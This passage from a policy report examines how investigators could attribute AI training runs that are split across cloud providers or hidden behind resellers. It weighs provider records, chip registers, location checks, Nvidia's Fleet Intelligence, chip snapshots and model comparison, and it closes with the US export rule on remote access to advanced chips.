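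Covenant-72B's training run also reverses the usual attribution problem, because the developer is public but the owners of the chips may be unknown. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join the run without approval. Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, from decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computing power and nobody is in charge. They knew of no fully decentralised run in 2025, but if one takes place, there may be no single developer to find.

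### What the records of several providers could show

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for AAAI, a major AI conference, Seferis and Fist (2026) make the most detailed argument that investigators could detect a divided run. They consider a developer that passes a partly trained model from one job to the next, and one that runs several jobs at the same time and has them exchange updates. In both cases, the jobs may be in several accounts at one provider or with several providers. They also consider a developer that disguises training as another kind of work.

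Seferis and Fist's method uses the amount and speed of each job's computing and its data traffic, all of which providers can already measure. It first collects every job that might be training. If the legal threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, it would collect jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, so that the parts of a larger run are included. For each customer, it then adds up the jobs that ran one after another, along with any parallel jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. An inspector reviews any customer whose total exceeds the legal threshold.

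In the example, each provider's share is 25 times the starting level, so the method would collect all four shares and add them up to 10²⁶ FLOP. It could detect the run even sooner, because it also flags customers whose chips are fast enough to train a leading model within three or four years. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in three years takes about 2,600 H100s at the speed assumed earlier, and each provider is renting out 8,000.

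The speed test doesn't require sharing records, but it would flag many innocent customers. According to the estimate of worldwide supply, about nine million H100-equivalents are available for anyone to rent, enough for more than 3,000 customers of that size. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford such runs.

They base their case on how training works, and did not test the method on real or simulated jobs. A developer can disguise a job by adding activity to it, but cannot remove the computing that training requires. They argue that distant copies of a very large model also have to exchange so much data that the traffic would stand out even after a thousandfold reduction, especially since it recurs at regular intervals. The method would fail, they say, if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently and combine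 them at the end, because there would be hardly any traffic to detect.

The argument about computing is stronger than the one about traffic. The experiments on distant training that Seferis and Fist cite used four servers and models of up to a billion parameters. Covenant-72B has since gone well beyond the thousandfold reduction, since its participants exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146:

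30 × 146 = 4,380

Each participant sent about 2 gigabytes per exchange. At the same compression, a model as large as Kimi K3 would need about 77 gigabytes. A provider's meters would record that much data, but many customers move files of that size for other reasons. The regular timing of the exchanges might still reveal the run, although Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the timing too.

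Between exchanges with other sites, each site is doing ordinary training. The experiments with current probes and chip counters recognised such training on single machines, without any traffic to other sites. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore goes too far when it repeats a claim that the new methods make each site's computing and data traffic indistinguishable from work unrelated to AI, though this may be true of the traffic.

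Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model. If a run is divided, the records of more firms matter, because a provider that hosts a quarter of the run needs only a quarter of the chips.

The other assumption is that a developer has a single customer identifier, since the method adds up the jobs run under one identifier. If four subsidiaries of the technology group each sign a contract with a different provider, the method counts them as four customers. It works only after somebody has established that the subsidiaries have the same parent, which is often the hardest part of an attribution.

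Investigators could attribute the run to one group with some confidence if they had evidence of both ownership and traffic. Learning that one group owns all four customers would show that it had enough computing power for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the group could have used that power to train four separate models. Finding that the four clusters were exchanging updates would show that they were probably carrying out a single run, but not who was behind it.

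### How a secret network might come to light

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has studied a more extreme case. Its proposed agreement would require the registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so the evader in its analysis secretly buys chips and spreads them over many sites, each below that limit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate that such a network could exceed every existing or proposed threshold, and rates ways of finding it.

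| Way of finding the network | Against a private developer | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| A register of chips that also checks their location | High | Medium |

Purchases are the most promising evidence for tracing a run to a private company. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $3.8 billion, because small sites are inefficient, and thinks spending on that scale would be easy to detect in a market economy. Auditors could also look for large purchases that a company had split into small ones.

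Network traffic is the least promising evidence. Most of it is encrypted, and each site could need less bandwidth than an ordinary American household connection provides. An internet company would have to pick the sites out from millions of subscribers. Seferis and Fist, who seem to disagree, have in mind a cloud provider, which knows which of its customers has rented thousands of AI chips.

Inspecting one site could produce evidence that leads to the others. But Rahman admits that a regulator might find a site and be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger run, which could lead to a dispute. Runs that use the newest training methods can also continue after losing a site, so he advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across the suspected network.

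Informants could expose a divided run because somebody has to install and maintain the machines at every site, and any of these people might talk. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the full study, refers to tens of thousands of sites and concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep them secret. The full study estimates that a run would need only about 4,700 sites for 10²⁶ FLOP and a few dozen for 10²⁵, and with a few dozen sites the chance that someone talks is much lower.

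Rahman concludes, more cautiously than the summary, that none of the methods would defeat a determined state by itself, but that together they would make secret networks detectable again. The ratings are his judgement, not the result of trials, and two of the strongest measures, a worldwide register of chips and a treaty that allows inspections, do not exist. The simulation is also uncertain at this scale because it relies on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and up to 16 copies, which Rahman extrapolates by factors of up to 300 and 250 respectively.

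A chip register would not reveal a developer that split a training run among four known providers, because the developer would buy no chips and each cluster would be where its owner had declared it. Inspectors would find lawful businesses. The most useful informants would be the developer's own engineers, since a technician at one provider may not know about the other three. Rahman suggests rewarding people who report unauthorised training runs. When he wrote, the US Senate had passed a bill that would offer rewards, but only for reports of chip export violations.

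Payments are easier to trace in a rental. At the market rate used earlier, each provider would bill about $48 million. If the parent company funded all four subsidiaries from one account, its bank could see the four payments together even though no provider could.

### Who could put the records together?

Tracing a divided run would require someone to collect records from competing providers, which would object to sharing their customer lists, as resellers would under a travel rule. Seferis and Fist would let providers exchange the information directly or send it to a central regulator, with identifiers in place of customers' names. A regulator is the better choice because it could compare the records without showing them to the providers' competitors.

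All providers would have to use the same identifier for a given customer, or a regulator could not match their records. Each record would also need a code for the ultimate parent, because a common code for each subsidiary would still leave four codes in the example. The Legal Entity Identifier, already used in finance, is a suitable model. It is a 20-character code, and its public register can also list a company's parents. Seferis and Fist do not say who would issue the identifiers or how a provider would verify them.

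The records would also have to cross borders. If only two of the four providers had to report, the regulator would find 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and would have no reason to look further. Seferis and Fist consider this mainly a political problem, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure and an international body. They suggest that providers could start sharing information voluntarily before then.

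No organization appears to combine such records. Seferis and Fist say reporting between providers is only partly in place, and Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was too slow to deal with divided runs. Governments have mostly asked developers to report on themselves. The European AI Office receives their notifications, and between October 2023 and January 2025 an American executive order required reports of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. These reports can be accurate because a developer knows the total computation used in its own run, but nobody can check them against the records of several providers.

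Governments have recently begun to collect some of the information needed to trace a divided run. The American export rule of November 2026 counts computing power across "linked data centers" and takes a customer's ultimate parent into account. However, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), each exporter is expected to keep its own records of foreign data centres' customer checks. These records will stay scattered among exporters unless officials request and combine them. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. That could give Malaysia a national record of where the chips are, but it would not identify the customers.

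*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's view that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require control over all distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is an exaggeration for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, because a regulator could ignore everyone who rents fewer than a thousand chips and still see all four shares in the example. His objection grows stronger as developers learn to split runs among more, smaller sites, since the regulator would then need records from many more providers. The paper itself warns that large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training continues to grow.

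## What can chips and finished models reveal about who trained?

Contracts, customer files and usage logs help investigators only if the firms that keep them are honest and hand them over. The hardware and the finished model offer evidence that is harder for a reseller to alter, although it does not include the customer's name. A chip has a serial number, takes a measurable time to respond to a signal, and holds part of the model in its memory during training. The finished model has billions of parameters, and two developers would not arrive at the same values by chance.

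### A register of chips

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip. It would link each chip's serial number to its final buyer and would need updating after every resale or loss. Counting the chips as they are made would be fairly easy, because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make efficient ones. An international group of governments would monitor these factories and follow the chips through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be held responsible.

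Inspectors would test the directory by checking the serial numbers of randomly chosen chips. A US criminal case suggests how a smuggler might try to defeat such checks. In March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to China. They allege that the scheme involved using heat guns to swap serial numbers and setting up dummy servers to fool auditors. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports instead that an intermediary bought $2.5 billion of servers, and that prosecutors say about $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in 2025.

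Someone with a heat gun can move a label, but many chips also have the number on it burned into their circuitry, where an inspector can read it electronically. A dummy server without a working chip would fail that test, so inspectors should insist on seeing the machines switched on.

Even a perfect register would identify only the owner of the chips, not the parties that rent them. In the invented chain, that owner is the financing company. At Abilene, the register would list Oracle and not OpenAI.

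### How a signal's travel time limits a chip's location

A register lists the address an owner declares, which may be false. In October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with shipping papers for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Location verification is meant to expose such rerouting.

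The usual method relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, and the signal has to cover the distance twice:

*Maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2*

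A signal cannot travel faster than light in fibre, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is usually much closer, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay. An operator can add more delay to make the chip appear farther away, but cannot make it appear closer. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since the chip must lie within range of all of them.

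How useful the test is depends on where the servers are. Hainan, China's nearest province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need nearly 20 milliseconds to respond to a server in Singapore. If a chip declared to be in Johor, just across the strait, responds in 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in China. If it takes 25 milliseconds, it could be in China or on a slow connection in Johor, and someone should inspect the site. The same test from Hong Kong would be almost useless, because much of southern China lies within 1,000 kilometres of the city.

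The method also depends on the key staying secret. Anyone who extracted it could use a computer in Johor to respond to location checks meant for a chip that is actually in Shenzhen. Shavit notes that hardware security experts generally expect an attacker with unlimited physical access to defeat a chip's protections. Remote checks therefore cannot fully replace inspections.

Location checks do not require a new invention. Two sources told Reuters in 2025 that Google's parent company already used something similar to track its own AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found that using signals was the cheapest of the methods Congress was considering, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que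 sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In 2025, Nvidia privately demonstrated a feature that estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia released its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, to all customers in May 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026). A data centre's operator installs a small program on its servers, which sends data on the chips to Nvidia's cloud. The operator can then view an inventory, find faulty equipment and check whether anyone has altered the chips' firmware (built-in software).

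The service was voluntary at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. In early November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring cloud companies in South-East Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user of the software.

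On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, so that the American government could audit where the chips were. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Even if each was as powerful as two H100s, that would be about 1 per cent of the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment after delivery but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

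A tenant renting bare-metal servers could leave out the monitoring program. So a neocloud that has promised Nvidia to use Fleet Intelligence would have to write the same promise into its customers' contracts.

According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia has set a 51 per cent minimum for services to non-Chinese firms, which applies worldwide but only to new deals. No location check can enforce this minimum, because a chip in Johor responds to a timing signal in the same way whether its user is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

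### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could reliably check whether anyone had diverted them. Location signals and "periodic on-site audits" would both qualify, and the department would choose the mechanism.

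Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be surprise audits, so an operator could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness if the department relies on audits alone, because dummy servers are most useful to an operator who knows when the auditor is coming. The quoted text applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it may leave out chips that are already abroad and stay where they are.

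The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than Foster's recollection, because a company is unlikely to impose a location tool on its customers if the tool cannot work.

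The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by 11 November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval lawmakers needed to attach it to the final package. The act was not yet law then, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

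### Recording what the chips computed

Shavit would go beyond location and record the training itself. At random moments, on average once every ten days in his example, the firmware would briefly stop the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory. It would calculate a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the copy. The hash would stay on the chip or go to a trusted server. The developer would store the copy, along with a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in the order used, and versions of the model saved during training.

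An inspector would later read the hashes on a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce the matching copies and transcripts. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the two sides would repeat only a few short segments. Each repeated segment should produce a model very close to the next saved version, but not identical, because rounding errors differ slightly between repetitions.

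The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose the neocloud in the invented chain had 100,000 chips, of which 32,000 took part in the run. After 90 days each of these would have recorded about nine hashes, so nearly all of them would hold evidence. The chance that a randomly chosen chip had no part in the run is 0.68. For six chips it is:

0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10

Inspecting six chips would therefore have a 90 per cent chance of revealing the run. Finding a run when nobody knows where to look takes far more work. Shavit estimated that detecting any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world would take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021.

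If the scheme worked, it would prove that particular chips had trained a particular model on particular data. It could also help with a run split among four providers, because the transcript should include the updates the sites exchanged. But Shavit assumes that the developer owns the chips. When the chips are rented, the inspector goes to the neocloud, which has the hashes but no transcript. The neocloud would have to request it from the reseller, and the reseller from the subsidiary. Only the developer could have created the transcript, but an intermediary might give it to the inspector and claim the run as its own.

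Forged transcripts are the main unsolved problem for Shavit's scheme. The scheme builds on "proof of learning", a method for showing that someone trained a given model, and researchers have found ways to fool the original version. Shavit's scheme has to withstand a better-equipped forger, who knows how the real run went and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the training. Rules could require a developer to register its data and settings before the run, when it could not yet know what the chips would record. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during the run.

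### Verification without a chip that both sides trust

Shavit's hashes come from the chip's firmware, so an inspector has to trust the company that wrote it. Rival states may not. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, describes a system that they could add to existing data centres. The "prover" operates the data centre, and the "verifier" wants to know what its chips are doing. The system would work as follows:

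1. Glass splitters copy the data passing between a group of AI servers and the outside world. A simple device, the network tap, turns the copy into hashes without interpreting it.
2. Both sides receive the hashes. The prover recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not sending out anything else.
3. The prover keeps the traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes down what the servers were doing at each time.
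4. The verifier later chooses some of the hashes at random. The prover must enter the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
5. The prover, the verifier and a third party each supply some of these computers. All three sets repeat the declared computation and compare results. If they agree, they release a short verdict, and if they disagree, an investigation begins.

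Each side thus has to trust only its own computers. The parts that both must inspect are simple optical ones, such as the splitters, which contain no circuits that could hide a backdoor. The number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction *p* of the prover's records is false, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If 0.1 per cent were false, the same chance would require about 3,000 checks.

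Some parts of the system already exist. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 commercial devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a switch that removes hidden messages from network traffic. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the computations of a small language model, though the software is not yet optimised for speed. No one has built the whole system or tested it against a determined attacker, and the draft leaves basic questions open, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

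The design also suits inference better than training. An inference server receives requests and returns answers over the links that the taps monitor, whereas the chips in a training run exchange most of their data with each other. The verifier would have to treat an entire training cluster as one group or tap its much faster internal links. Engineers are still testing whether they can tap those links cheaply.

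The taps would link each computation to a time and a set of machines, but not to a tenant. In Cankaya's worst case, a government and all its companies act as a single prover, so it makes no difference which of them ordered the computation. That assumption is reasonable for a treaty between rival states, but it does not help an official who needs to know which foreign company rented the servers in Malaysia. The tapped traffic would include the engineers' logins, and the two sides could agree to disclose where these came from, but a reseller's gateway would still hide their origin.

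### Backdoors, secrets and tampering

China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a backdoor into Chinese systems. Nvidia denies this, and security specialists cited by TRT World think a chip's location can be checked without weakening its security. Nvidia has also published the code of its monitoring program, which cannot switch chips off. Publishing the code is a good answer to concerns about the program, but outsiders cannot inspect what Nvidia's cloud service does with the data.

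Foreign customers also have to consider what the US government may require next. In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips should not have "kill switches" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). The Chip Security Act would only let officials locate a chip, but Foster has announced a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before connecting.

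A timing check reveals little more than the country a chip is in. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy the chips are and how well the links between them are working. Researchers have recognised training from similar measurements, so a customer has reason to ask who can read this data. Shavit and Cankaya protect trade secrets by giving the inspector only hashes and doing the detailed checks on isolated machines. The developer still has to store its data and intermediate models for longer, and a thief might find them. Cankaya concedes that a leak of just a few bits from the isolated machines could matter.

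Shavit expects inspectors to catch most tampering, because most physical attacks damage a chip in ways they could find afterwards. Cankaya adds guards and cameras, because no seal is certain to stop a state. Both assume that a cheater wants to keep looking honest. A smuggler who has already moved the chips may not care and can disconnect them from the network, though the owner would then have to explain why they had stopped responding.

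Honest operators can also fail a check, for example if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory and makes a hash wrong. A cheater could falsely claim the same thing happened, so Cankaya wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how to tell an error from an attempt to cheat.

### What the finished model shows

Investigators who have a model but no access to the chips can test whether it derives from another model. If they have both models' parameters, they can compare them directly. Shavit points out that even the part of a model on one chip, with each parameter rounded to a single bit, could take far more than 2 to the power of a million different values. If long stretches of two models' parameters are nearly identical, the models almost certainly have a common origin. Further training gradually changes the parameters, so investigators have to look for similarity as well as exact matches, and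 the test becomes less reliable as the differences grow.

If the parameters of one model are secret, investigators can compare only the two models' answers. Similar answers are weaker evidence than similar parameters, because developers train on much of the same internet text, some of which other models wrote. Comparing answers is also the only comparison that could support the White House's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable. A distilled model has its own parameters, so Kimi K3's need not resemble Fable's even if the accusation is true.

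False matches become a problem when investigators compare a model with many candidates. If a test wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, comparing one suspect model with 1,000 unrelated ones would produce about ten false matches. A match also doesn't show which model came first, so investigators would have to establish that from release dates or other records.

Even a match that is certain connects one model to another, not to a firm. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and train it further, so a model derived from it could come from almost anywhere. A match with an unreleased model narrows the search to people who had access to its parameters, but these may include a business partner or a thief. Shavit warns that people can copy parameters without leaving a trace.

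Proof of learning comes closest to connecting a model to its developer, because only the developer should have the full training transcript. It was originally meant to help developers prove that a model was theirs. A firm that wants to hide its role will not volunteer a transcript, but one found on its servers would be very strong evidence that it trained the model.

### Connecting the machine to the customer

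Rented chips work the same way for every customer, so investigators have to combine technical evidence with commercial records. The table shows what some combinations could establish.

| Evidence combined | What it could establish | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and location check | A known owner's chips are in the declared country | Who uses them |
| Location check and a rental contract for the same serial numbers | The customer of record had these chips, in this country, during this period | The developer, if the customer is a reseller or a shell company |
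| The same two records and a workload measurement | Somebody trained a model under this contract | Which model, and for whom |
| Snapshots from the chips and a published model | These chips trained this model | Whether the publisher ordered the run or acquired the model later |

A location record and a contract are the easiest to combine because both often already exist. If the contract promises only a number of chips, investigators also need the neocloud's record of which machines it assigned to the customer. With these records, investigators could trace the invented chain only as far as the reseller.

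Nvidia may already be collecting two of these pieces. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which is based on reporting by The Information, says that neoclouds must submit lists of their customers and how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The company could use Fleet Intelligence to compare the chips' locations with the names of the intended customers. But a list drawn up before delivery describes the neocloud's plans, and a reseller would appear on it under its own name.

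If a snapshot taken late in the run closely matched a model that the group in State C later published, investigators could connect the chips to the group without the contracts or the reseller's help. They would need to see the stored parameters themselves, because a hash shows only whether two files are identical.

For now, investigators mainly have counts and locations of chips. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of Megaspeed that his company had "studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". Such a count, like the census of processors that Megaspeed has announced, could show where the chips are but not who has used them.

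## What must sellers of chips and computing power check under United States rules?

Until 19 November 2026, American export law mostly covered where a chip went and who received it. A firm that shipped Nvidia processors to Malaysia did not clearly have to find out who would log in to them. An interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since that date, requires sellers to find out who rents the computing power and who owns those customers. It also gives foreign data centres a strong reason to keep records that investigators have so far lacked.

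### How the controls moved from chips to computing power

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to commodities, software and technology, and BIS long regarded cloud computing as a service that they did not cover. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's earlier advice that a firm providing computational capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". On that view, letting an engineer in Beijing use a chip in Singapore was not an export, although sending the chip to Beijing was.

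BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to a blog post in National Law Review (2026), firms could no longer freely export advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. A Chinese group therefore could not simply buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule did not expressly state whether a chip was also "for" a company that only rented time on it, and many companies assumed that it was not.

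In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled Egan and Heim's scheme and, unlike export controls, would have covered chips inside the United States. The department had not finalised it when the administration changed a year later.

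A week before it left office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It would have exempted 18 allies and partners, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). A buyer could also have received chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 1,700 H100s, each year without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split its authorisation programme for data centres in two, partly because the building's owner, the servers' owner and the user of the computing power may be different parties.

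The AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled exports of a trained model's parameters if the developer kept them private and used 10²⁶ or more operations in training (Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025)). BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repeals it. The repeal removes a control that depended on the size of a training run. The remaining controls apply to chips and access to them, regardless of the model they are used to train.

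Direct sales to China became easier in the meantime. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. Eastland reports that the administration allowed H200 sales on this basis, although Nvidia has since stopped making the chip.

### A threshold of 758 chips

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November and said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen this happen before. WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS must now interpret the rule and issue licenses under it.

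An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it may still change the details.

Under the rule's main provision, a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the seller knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

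A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

In 16-bit arithmetic the chip is half as fast but each operation is twice as long, so the result is the same. The number of H100s at the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre would exceed the threshold with 758 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. According to a National Law Review blog post, 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s would also be enough. A Beijing filing linked 32 B300 servers to Moonshot, which would just exceed the threshold if they were in a data centre outside the United States and China.

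DeepSeek's V3 model shows what a developer could do with that much hardware. The company reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips but the same TPP. On 758 chips this would take:

2,788,000 ÷ 758 ÷ 24 ≈ 153 days

A developer just below the threshold could therefore train a model like V3 in about five months. V3 was among the best models available to download when it came out in December 2024. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research and failed experiments, so the whole project would take longer. The threshold is a much tighter limit for the largest models. At the speed assumed for the invented chain, 758 H100s would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

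The threshold measures capacity regardless of use. A Chinese company that rents 758 H100s to answer its customers' questions counts the same as one that rents them to train a new model, even though the rule's stated aim, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to hinder training. The rule is easier to apply because sellers don't have to classify workloads, but the resulting records will usually not show whether anyone trained a model.

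### Headquarters, intermediaries and linked sites

The headquarters test applies regardless of where a company is registered. Apex is a Singapore company, and its ultimate parent, Alibaba Group Holding, is registered in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Hangzhou. The test therefore covers Alibaba, even though no company in this chain is registered in China.

The test is less decisive when a company has changed its structure. A start-up founded in Beijing might move its head office to Singapore and have no Chinese parent. Under the rule, data centres should therefore ask about direct and indirect control as well as ownership, so that companies can't escape through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes this as an expansive reading of "ultimate parent". Control is harder to prove than an address because it may depend on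 a private agreement or on who provides the money.

Covered companies also can't avoid the rule by renting through someone else, because it applies to computing power provided "to or for" them. According to Holland & Knight, it extends to a customer from another country that trains or helps to train models for a covered company, or provides models to it. That last condition covers more than investigators usually mean by attribution. If a Malaysian firm trains a model for itself and later sells access to a firm in Shanghai, the Malaysian firm is still the developer, but under the rule its sales could matter to the company that supplied the chips.

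On WilmerHale's reading, the threshold applies to the total that covered companies receive at a site, so two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would exceed it together. BIS also counts "linked data centres" together, meaning separate sites that share resources and workloads and operate as one. A digital link is enough, so an operator cannot split one cluster across several buildings and treat each as a separate data centre.

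In the example of a run divided among four providers, each provider rents out 8,000 H100s. That is more than ten times the threshold, so the rule would apply to each of them separately if the developer were Chinese. To stay below the threshold everywhere, the developer would need at least 43 sites:

32,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 42.3

It is unclear whether those 43 sites would count as linked. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked sites as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. This description fits a single operator's network well. But if 43 competing providers are connected only by a tenant's software, none of them may know that the others are involved, so a seller could hardly add up the tenant's access across all of them.

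### What a seller must find out

To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a seller of AI chips now has to obtain information about the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover whether covered persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the centre's customers. This goes further than in most trades, where a seller only needs to know its own customer.

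"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so deliberately not asking is no defence. Under the new rule, if a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS also presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. A data centre that withholds a customer's identity may therefore not get the chips.

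This presumption is especially important for resale. Suppose that State C in the invented chain is China. The run uses 32,000 H100s, about 42 times the threshold, but the neocloud's customer is a reseller in State B that may have no Chinese owners, so a seller that asks only about the neocloud's direct customers could find nothing wrong. But a neocloud that doesn't know who uses 32,000 of its chips could hardly provide enough information to verify compliance. A cautious seller would insist that the neocloud question the reseller, and the reseller question the subsidiary, until someone named the group in State C.

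A dishonest reseller could still name someone else. If its documents were convincing and nothing else looked suspicious, the seller might have no knowledge of a violation. The rule makes it harder for the seller to claim ignorance, but it does not give the seller a way to check what happens on the chips.

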